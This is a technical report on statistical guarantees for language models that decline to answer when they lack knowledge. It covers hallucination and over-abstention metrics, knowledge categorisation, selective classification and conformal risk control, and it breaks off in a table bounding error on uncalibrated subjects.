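# Abstention guarantees for language models finetuned on a small part of what they know

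## What finetuning touches and what coverage means

A large language model, a program that continues text, acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. In finetuning, developers then train the model on a far smaller set of examples of the responses they want. One such response is abstention, which here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also uses the word for refusing harmful requests, which is a separate matter. Finetuning examples can mention only a small fraction of the facts a model learned in pretraining, so it is an open question whether abstention learned from them, or a statistical guarantee attached to it, holds for subjects the examples never mention.

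The base model is the model before the finetuning in question. Some base models have only been pretrained. Others have also been instruction-tuned (finetuned on requests paired with suitable responses) and may already abstain to some degree.

The usual test of what a model has stored is closed-book question answering, a name that comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). The model gets a question with no article or search engine to consult, so its answer has to come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models in this setting often hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date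 is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little evidence for one that appears only once in its pretraining text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, their analysis predicts that a base model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of all birthdays. Later training fails to remove the guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstention scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

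### The opposite failure

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is useless. Over-abstention, the opposite failure to hallucination, is declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. Wen and colleagues report that finetuning on abstention examples can cause it. An error rate should therefore be reported with the answer rate, which is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. Error among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. Error over all questions is the share of all questions, including those the model declines, that get a wrong answer.

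Two small models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests knowledge of entities, show how much these numbers can differ. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable responses to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. The whole difference comes from abstention. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. The error rate among answered questions was therefore 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma. In the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. *KGHaluBench* classes this as over-abstention, but a high abstention rate doesn't establish that unless we also know that the models had the answers.

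Published "hallucination rates" also need careful reading. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and at most 56% of the answers it gave were wrong. The paper's headline index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested.

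### Three meanings of coverage

Research on classifiers that may decline to predict uses "coverage" for the share of inputs that get a prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ makes predictions and $g(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier predicts on input $x$ and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of $g$, and selective risk is the average error over the inputs where $g$ equals 1:

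$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. These quantities are the same as the answer rate and the error among answers, and this report uses those plainer names from here on.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of candidate answers in place of a single one, has its own coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it as the probability that the set contains the truth, and they require

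$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

for an error level $\alpha$ that the user picks. The split version of the method needs a calibration set: questions with known answers, kept out of training. It scores how badly each true answer fits the model's predictions and sorts the scores. With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every candidate answer whose score does not exceed the cutoff. The truth then lands in the set at least 90% of the time, however poor the model, provided that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable (one could shuffle them together without changing their joint distribution). A poor model just gets larger sets. A set of all 366 possible birthdays has perfect coverage. The term for this quantity below is conformal coverage.

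Conformal coverage does not bound the error rate among the answers a system gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts from this difference. Suppose a system produces prediction sets for 100 questions, and 90 of the sets contain the correct answer. If the system answers only when its set has a single member, and this happens 20 times, all ten misses could be among those 20. Coverage would still be 90%, but half of the answers given would be wrong.

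Coverage can also mean, in the everyday sense, the share of a model's knowledge that a dataset or a guarantee extends to. This report uses "reach" for that sense and calls the reach of the finetuning data the touched share. Subjects (kinds of fact, domains, entities) that appear in the finetuning data are touched, and the rest are untouched. A system can have a 90% answer rate and 90% conformal coverage on its test questions while its finetuning data reach almost nothing of what the model has stored.

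### How small the touched share is

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on invented biographies whose information content they could compute exactly. Storage peaked at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

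Now suppose that a finetuning set contains 16,000 facts, and allow 30 bits for each:

$$\frac{16{,}000 \times 30}{2 \times 7 \times 10^9} = \frac{4.8 \times 10^5}{1.4 \times 10^{10}} \approx 0.003\%$$

That is about one part in 29,000. The calculation is an illustration with assumed inputs. Nobody has measured this share in a real model.

Thirty bits per fact is a high estimate. In the invented biographies, a person's six attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender) total 47.6 bits, an average of about 8 each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts a founding year at about 9 bits. At 9 bits per fact, the share of facts that finetuning touches drops to 0.001%.

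The capacity figure is less certain. It applies to facts that appear about 1,000 times in training, and Allen-Zhu and Li found only 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits using random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk text with one part useful text, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. If a 7-billion-parameter model were that inefficient throughout, it would hold 350 million bits, one-fortieth of the original estimate, and the 16,000 facts would still make up only 0.14% of them.

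This share is even smaller for larger models. Li tested open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that factual recall still grows with parameter count, but found no sign that newer models hold more than older ones of the same size. If a model with 1.6 trillion parameters stores 2 bits per parameter, the same 16,000 facts are 0.000015% of what it can hold.

The percentage counts only the facts that the finetuning data mention. Learned abstention may still spread to other facts, because finetuning changes weights that the model also uses for every other question. But with coverage this small, abstention can't be checked exhaustively, so any confidence about facts outside the data has to come from generalisation.

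### Deciding what a model knows

Teaching a model to abstain on what it doesn't know requires first finding out what it knows. A widely used procedure for this is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised it for an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* on how new facts in finetuning affect old ones. They used a PaLM 2-S model that had only been pretrained, and took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", built from entries in the Wikidata database.

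For each question they built ten prompts, each with a different random set of four solved examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness (temperature 0.5), for a total of 170 answers per question. The question's category depends on which of these answers match the correct one.

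| Category | Definition | Share of facts | Example question (correct answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
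| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | No answer of either sort is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

Below, known facts are those in the first three rows, and an unfamiliar question is one that needs knowledge the base model lacks or holds only weakly. Later work sometimes uses coarser categories. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) has three: always right, sometimes right and never right.

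The Unknown label is fairly reliable. After finetuning on other facts, the models of Gekhman and colleagues answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly. The label isn't perfect, because the procedure requires an exact match with the reference answer. Of 100 answers that failed to match, 90 were wrong and ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The Known label seems less reliable, because one correct answer in 170 tries is enough for a question to count as Known, and some kinds of question are easy to guess. Only 5% of the "Which country is [E] located in?" questions were labelled Unknown, against 53% of "Where was [E] born?" Lucky guesses from a short list of countries presumably explain some of that difference.

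More seriously, a fact labelled Unknown may still be in the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet a classifier that reads its internal activations ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (from subject to object and back). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning.

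Where the pretraining text is public, researchers can search it for the answers instead of testing the model. *NanoKnow* (2026) does this for a family of small open models, which are more accurate on questions whose answers occur in the text. But finding an answer in the text doesn't prove that the model stored it, either. For abstention, the sampling test is probably the fairest of these, since what matters to a user is whether the model can produce the answer when asked. However, it will sometimes assign "I don't know" labels to facts that are stored in the weights and that another prompt, or some reasoning, would elicit.

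### Four distances from the finetuning data

"Untouched" covers a lot of ground. A test question can lie at any of these distances from the finetuning examples:

1. New facts of the same kind. The data contain "Where is [E] located?" for some places, and the test asks it about others.
2. New kinds of fact. The data contain locations and birthplaces, and the test asks who founded a company or wrote a book.
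3. New domains or question formats, such as a move from short trivia to law, or to multiple-choice questions that also require reasoning.
4. Entities that do not exist, such as an invented town or a made-up scientist.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) used test sets for both new facts and new kinds of fact. They finetuned on 6,142 examples from 12 relations (kinds of fact), and no subject or answer appeared in both training and test data. For the new kinds of fact, they set aside another 12 relations, then dropped five as too close to the trained ones. For instance, they dropped "Where did [E] die?" because it may draw on the same knowledge as "Where was [E] born?" Few studies are this strict, and under a looser split, a kind of fact the model was trained on can be counted as new.

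*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) argues that a robust abstention mechanism should work across all new domains and formats, and its tests include general-knowledge exams and the detection of propaganda techniques in news articles. Whether finetuning can produce such a mechanism is disputed. Wen and colleagues found researchers divided over whether models learn abstention as a general capability.

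Questions about invented entities have no correct answer, so a model cannot over-abstain on them, and every definite answer is an error. They are convenient for testing because nobody has to establish what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues considered using fake facts as their new knowledge but decided against it because a model may treat them differently from real facts it doesn't know. Questions about invented entities can also be closer to the finetuning data than their place at the end of the list suggests. "Where is [invented town] located?" has exactly the form of a trained question, and a model might handle it better than a real question about contract law.

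A guarantee computed from a calibration set and a behavior learned in finetuning could each fail at any of these distances, and not necessarily at the same one.

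## Guarantees for a model that may decline to answer

A developer can make a model abstain without changing its weights. The system attaches a confidence score to each answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the score falls below a threshold. Whether this comes with a guarantee depends on how the developer sets the threshold and which questions they use to set it.

### Chow's rule

The idea of letting a model decline to answer predates language models. Chalkidis and Savani (2021), in *Trading via Selective Classification*, trace it to work from 1970 on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The best-known rule from that period is named after C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and a rejection, meaning no prediction, has a loss of $c$ between 0 and 1. Chow's rule is to reject when the largest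 class probability is below $1 - c$. If the loss for a rejection is a fifth of the loss for an error, the classifier should predict only when the largest class probability is at least 80%.

To prove this, suppose the most likely class for an input has probability $p$. Predicting that class has expected loss $1 - p$, predicting any other class has at least that much, and rejecting has loss $c$. Predicting therefore has lower expected loss than rejecting exactly when $1 - p < c$, or equivalently $p > 1 - c$. The rule chooses the option with the lowest expected loss on every input, and the total expected loss is an average over inputs, so no other rule can do better.

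Each prediction the rule accepts has at most a $c$ chance of being wrong, so the error rate among answers is also at most $c$. On the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize, $c = 1$, so the rule never rejects a prediction.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If a model assigns 90% to answers that are correct only 60% of the time, then with $c = 0.2$ the rule accepts these answers at an average cost of 0.4, although rejecting them would cost 0.2. Accurate probabilities are harder to get from language models, because they have no fixed list of classes. One correct answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, note that the probability of a text depends heavily on its length. The cost $c$ can be just as hard to determine. Geifman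 and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

Much of the later work therefore replaces costs with targets. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) distinguish two versions. One sets a minimum answer rate and minimizes the error among answers, and the other sets a maximum error and answers as often as possible. They separate both from novelty rejection, where a system declines inputs that look unlike its training data. The methods below don't check for novelty, so a model will answer a question about a subject that finetuning didn't cover whenever the confidence score is high enough.

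### The trade-off between answering and erring

El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification" in 2010 and studied how the error rate among answers changes with the answer rate. One can plot this relationship by sorting the questions from highest to lowest model confidence, then lowering the confidence threshold one question at a time and recording both rates. For example, suppose a model's answers to ten questions, in order of falling confidence, are right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

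| Questions answered | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Error among answers | 0% | 33% | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Error over all ten questions | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The fraction of the model's answers that are wrong can rise or fall as it answers more questions, because each extra right answer dilutes the earlier mistakes. The fraction of all questions that it answers wrongly can only stay level or rise, which makes it much easier to bound.

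The curve depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so a score needn't be a true probability to be useful. A perfect score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With a useless score, the error rate among answers stays the same however often the model declines. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the network answering 60% of the time. The error rate among answers was 10% when the score was the network's largest output probability. It was over 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied across reruns with random parts of the network switched off.

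### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

A curve drawn from a sample is only an estimate. If a developer picks a threshold because it had 2% error on the sample, the true figure could be 4%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, allows for this. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled examples drawn independently from the same source as the future inputs, a target error $r^*$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. It then works as follows:

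1. Score the $m$ examples and sort them by confidence.
2. Take the score of the middle example as a candidate threshold, and treat every example that scores at least as high as answered.
3. Count the answered examples, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. Then solve this equation for $b$, where $\delta'$ is a share of the total $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

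4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, which means answering more. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, and after $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps return the last threshold along with its bound.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. The solution is therefore the error rate at which so few errors would be rare.

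Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance, so no search is involved. The model answers 400 of the calibration questions and gets 8 wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. With $\delta' = 0.05$, the equation gives $b \approx 3.6\%$. If the true error rate were 3.6%, only one sample in 20 would contain eight or fewer errors, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the error rate among answers is at most 3.6%. This bound doesn't depend on how many questions the model declined.

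Searching for a threshold makes the bound worse, because each candidate is another chance to draw a sample with unusually few errors. Selection with Guaranteed Risk corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of search steps. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, so the corrected value $\delta'$ is 0.005, and the same 8 errors in 400 answers give a bound of 4.6%. This correction still looks too small, because the errors counted at each step determine the next threshold, so the ten thresholds are not fixed in advance. Correcting for every threshold the search could have reached would mean dividing $\delta$ by up to 1,000, which would raise the bound to about 6.3%.

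Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object to the binary search for a different reason, which is that the error rate among answers can both rise and fall as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose the limit in the ten-question example is 20%. A search that tries the threshold with three answers, finds 33% error and moves to stricter thresholds will never reach the one with six answers, where the error is 17%. The procedure still reports a bound for the threshold it ends on, but that bound may exceed the limit.

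The method worked well on images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network with 93.54% accuracy. They chose the threshold on about 5,000 images and tested it on about 5,000 others, with $\delta = 0.001$. With a target error of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The test error stayed below the bound at all six targets they tried. On ImageNet, where a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the network's top five, they could guarantee 2% error while answering almost 60% of images.

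### Conformal abstention

A limit on error over all questions avoids the search problem, since that quantity never falls as the system answers more. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction to quantities of this kind. Their method bounds the average of any loss that cannot increase as some setting becomes more cautious. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied it to abstention, with the confidence threshold as the setting, and tested it on Gemini Pro, an instruction-tuned Google model from 2023. In the main version, the procedure runs like this:

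1. Take the model's greedy answer to a question, then sample ten more answers with some randomness (temperature 0.9).
2. Ask the model how many of the ten mean the same as the first. The score is the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each.
3. Abstain if the score is below a threshold $\lambda$.
4. On $n$ calibration questions, compute $L(\lambda)$, the share of all $n$ that get a wrong answer at threshold $\lambda$. An abstention counts as no error. Choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

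$$\frac{n}{n+1} L(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

Multiplying both sides of the last condition by $n + 1$ shows that the number of wrong answers plus one must not exceed $\alpha(n+1)$. With 500 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is 25.05, so the developer may lower the threshold as long as the model gives at most 24 wrong answers on the calibration set.

The extra one matters mainly when there are few calibration questions. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a set of fewer than 19 cannot satisfy the condition even with no errors, so the system must abstain on every question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues saw this with 10 and 15 calibration questions. When they left out the extra one, the error on one dataset with 10 calibration questions was 7.9%, above the 5% limit.

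### Why exchangeability is enough

A count on 500 old questions can bound the error on a new one without any assumptions about the model. The argument in *Conformal Risk Control* instead assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution.

We add the new question to the 500 and assume for now that we know whether the model's answer to it is wrong. We then find the lowest threshold at which the model answers at most 5% of the 501 questions wrongly, which is at most 25 questions. If the questions are exchangeable, their order carries no information, so the new question is equally likely to be any of the 501. The chance that it is one of those answered wrongly is therefore at most 25/501, or 4.99%.

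The developer can't compute this threshold because they don't know whether the new answer is wrong. The conformal rule counts it as wrong in advance, which is where the extra one comes from. The resulting threshold is therefore at least as strict as the ideal one. A stricter threshold can only replace answers with abstentions, so it can't add wrong answers, and the 4.99% still holds.

As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds even if the model and the score are poor. A useless score leads to more abstention. Exchangeability is also a weaker assumption than independence. If someone draws 501 questions from a fixed list without replacement, each draw affects the next, but the questions are still exchangeable.

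This condition is still hard to meet in practice. The calibration questions and the new question have to come from the same process, which rules out calibrating on questions a developer made up and then deploying to real users. The model also has to stay the same, because the old scores and error counts no longer apply if someone finetunes it after calibration. The developer can't use the calibration questions to design the score either, because the model would then look more reliable on them than on new ones.

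The proof of a conformal guarantee does not use the finetuning data. The calibration questions determine which subjects the guarantee covers, so it can cover subjects absent from the finetuning data. Suppose a tenth of users' questions are about chemistry and the finetuning data contain no chemistry. A calibration set sampled from users' questions will be about a tenth chemistry, and the bound on the average will include those questions. If the calibration set has no chemistry, the new question is no longer equally likely to be any of the 501, and the proof fails at that step.

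### What the average leaves open

The 5% is an average over both the test question and the draw of the calibration set, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state in their textbook account. A particular calibration set can therefore produce a threshold whose true error is above 5%. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example from medical imaging, where the target was to miss at most 10% of the pixels that belong to gut polyps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. So a large fraction of the splits must have missed more than 10%, although some of the spread is noise from the 781 test images.

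A developer who has only one calibration set may prefer a statement about that set, which the binomial equation provides. With 24 wrong answers in 500 questions, the error over all questions is at most 6.7% with 95% confidence. The developer does not need to divide $\delta$, even after searching for the threshold, because the true error changes in only one direction as the threshold rises.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested high-probability versions, but some of their results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. With ten calibration questions and a 10% error limit, one version answered 99.6% of the test questions and got 12.3% of all questions wrong. Even with no errors on the ten calibration questions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 26%, so that version should have abstained on every test question.

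A bigger limitation, for someone reading the answers, is that the bound covers all questions and not just the answered ones. The two error rates are linked by

$$\text{error over all questions} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{error among answers}$$

If a system's errors are limited to 5% of all questions and it answers half of them, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong. If it answers only a tenth of them, half of its answers can be wrong. A system can even meet the limit by abstaining at random. If a model that is wrong on 20% of questions declines three quarters of them at random, its error rate over all questions drops to 5%, but 20% of the answers it gives are still wrong.

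The published results come from two datasets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 1,000 short trivia questions from TriviaQA. Temporal Sequences has 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere, given where others saw them during the day. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets (800 and 3,200 questions) for the agreement score and a simpler score, the log-probability of the greedy answer. The last column is the error over all questions divided by the answer rate.

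| Dataset and limit | Score | Answer rate | Error over all questions | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | Agreement | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 45.6% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Agreement | 88.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Log-probability | 62.9% | 14.3% | 23% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Agreement | 66.9% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 38.6% | 3.8% | 10% |
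| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Agreement | 88.3% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 78.1% | 8.4% | 11% |

The error over all questions stayed within the limit every time. But on TriviaQA at the 10% limit, using the agreement score to choose which questions to decline seems to have worked little better than choosing at random. Gemini Pro's error rate was about 20% when it answered nearly everything, and about 20% of its answers were still wrong after it declined 65% of the questions. At the looser 20% limit, 16% of its answers were wrong. The test set had only 200 questions, so the stricter limit left about 70 answers and the gap between 16% and 20% could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra abstention made the answers more trustworthy.

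A cruder version of the score, which only counted matching answers, did worse. At the 10% limit with 300 or more calibration questions, the system using it declined every question. This suggests that even when all ten extra answers matched the first, the model was wrong often enough to exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement cannot catch an error the model makes consistently.

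Agreement worked much better on Temporal Sequences, where it cut the error rate among answers from about 12% to 5%. But each of those puzzles contains all the facts needed to solve it, so the result shows that agreement can detect faulty reasoning. It is less relevant to whether a model abstains when it lacks knowledge.

The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. For the puzzles, Gemini Pro itself judged whether an answer matched the reference, and a manual check of 100 answers found four misjudgments. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow for a true error rate up to five percentage points above the measured one, a margin as large as the limit itself when the limit is 5%.

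### Bounds on the answers actually given

Gemini Pro's accuracy in these tests is out of date, but the gap between the two error rates would be the same for any model. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that users can see whether a system has answered, so the useful quantity is the chance that an answer is correct when the system gives one.

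Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to error among answers. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that if a loss can rise as well as fall as the threshold gets stricter, the rule's true average loss can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. A standard repair replaces each question's loss at a given threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. This repair has a guarantee for calibration sets of any size. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) contrasts it with a milder repair that adjusts only the average curve and is guaranteed only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

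The first repair is useless for abstention. To keep the error rate among answers at most $r$, we can assign a loss of $1 - r$ to a wrong answer, $-r$ to a right answer and 0 to an abstention. The average loss is then at or below zero exactly when the error rate among answers is at most $r$. The repair raises the loss of a right answer from $-r$ to 0, because a stricter threshold would turn that answer into an abstention. Right answers then no longer offset wrong ones, so no threshold can pass.

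*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. First, a loss that only falls makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one example does little harm. Second, stability alone is enough to control the loss. Guarantees are therefore possible for other losses if someone can show that the procedure is stable.

Dong and Shinnou's *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* returns to the binomial bound but drops the binary search. The developer fixes a list of $K$ thresholds before looking at the calibration results, computes a bound for each with $\delta' = \delta / K$, and uses the threshold with the highest answer rate among those whose bound is within the requested limit. If there are none, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. Because it checks every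 threshold on the list, it won't miss a dip in the error curve. With 100 thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, the running example of 8 errors in 400 answers would give a certified upper bound of 5.5% on the error rate among answers.

Their theorem is stated for exchangeable data, but the proof uses independent draws because the binomial formula doesn't hold without them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou scanned every calibration score as a possible threshold and used the full $\delta$ for each one. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tests candidates in a set order without dividing $\delta$ but requires stopping at the first failure. The published procedure continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes, so the results below show how the method behaves but don't test the theorem. These results are for TriviaQA with the exact binomial bound, averaged over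 up to 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Model | Error if it answers everything | Answer rate at 5% limit | Error among answers at 5% limit | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% limit | Answer rate at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 | 51.7% |
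| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 4 | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 3.9% | 0 | 92.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 | 56.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 3.7% | 0 | 89.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 | 93.7% |

The scores were useful for most of these models. LLaMA-3.1-8B cut its error rate among answered questions from 11.5% to 4.2% and still answered more than 70% of the questions. The answer rate depends on both accuracy and how well the score ranks the answers. For example, Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors overall than OpenChat-3.5 but answered fewer questions at the 5% limit.

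Vicuna-7B got a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and its error in that split was 5.7%, above the limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which says that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the method either returns no threshold or returns a good one. When a model can barely meet the limit, nearly all of that probability comes from returning no threshold, and any threshold the method does return may be the result of a lucky calibration set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B got a threshold in 14 of 100 splits at the 5% limit. In those splits, its error averaged 5.5% and it answered 4% of the questions.

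The low error rates in the second column also need some caution. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if an automatic measure of its similarity to the reference reached 0.6. Under this grading, a 3-billion-parameter model got 16.3% of TriviaQA wrong, while Gemini Pro got about 20% wrong in the tests by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The two groups used different samples of questions, but lenient grading seems a more likely explanation than the small model knowing more trivia. A 5% error bound therefore covers only the answers that the lenient grading counts as wrong.

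Xu and colleagues first control the answer rate. Their system answers when an uncertainty score is at or below a cutoff, which they set as in split conformal prediction. With 999 calibration questions and a desired answer rate of 60%, the cutoff is the 600th smallest score. If the scores are exchangeable and contain no ties, the system will answer a new question with a probability of at least 60% and less than 60.1%. This step needs no reference answers because it controls only how often the system answers.

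A second bound covers correctness. Let $c$ be the number of calibration questions that the model gets right, and let $1 - \beta$ be, roughly, the share of those right answers that fall within the cutoff. With $1 - \alpha$ as the desired answer rate, Xu and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to get

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \geq \frac{1 - \beta}{1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

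Suppose the model gets 500 of the 999 questions right, and 400 of those are among the 600 it would answer. The share $1-\beta$ is then 400/501, and the bound comes to 66.5%. The observed share of correct answers is 400/600, or 66.7%, so the bound leaves almost no room for sampling error. This is because the derivation treats $c/n$, the accuracy in this particular calibration set, as the model's true accuracy, and treats $\beta$ as fixed beforehand. With 95% confidence and a cutoff fixed in advance, the binomial method would certify only about 63% from the same counts. The bound on correctness is therefore closer to an estimate, though the bound on the answer rate is sound.

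In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-4B and two Llama models, the gain came mostly from a better score, which combines the model's output probabilities with measurements of how strongly the layers thought to store facts shape each token of the answer. Such scores are commonly judged by the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. For Gemma, this rose from 71% with output probabilities alone to 82% on a set of simple factual questions, and from 53% to 71% on grade-school arithmetic problems. Averaged over six datasets, 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the scores they compared. The method needed a lot of labelled data. They used 80% of each dataset to build the score and the remaining 20% to calibrate and test it, so every test question came from a dataset that had also been used to build the score.

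## When most questions fall outside the calibration data

A developer who holds back part of a finetuning dataset for calibration gets a guarantee for the subjects in that dataset. Users will also ask about other subjects, and the conformal proof does not cover those questions. The overall guarantee weakens as these questions become more common.

### A bound for mixed questions

Suppose a share $p$ of users' questions is about the calibrated subjects, in the same proportions as in the calibration set. On those subjects, the abstention threshold keeps the error over all questions at or below $\alpha$. We assume nothing about the remaining questions, so the model might answer all of them and be wrong every time. The overall error is a weighted average of the two parts, which gives

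$$\text{error over all questions} \leq p\,\alpha + (1 - p)$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound works out as follows.

| Share of questions on calibrated subjects | Upper bound on error over all questions |
|---|---|
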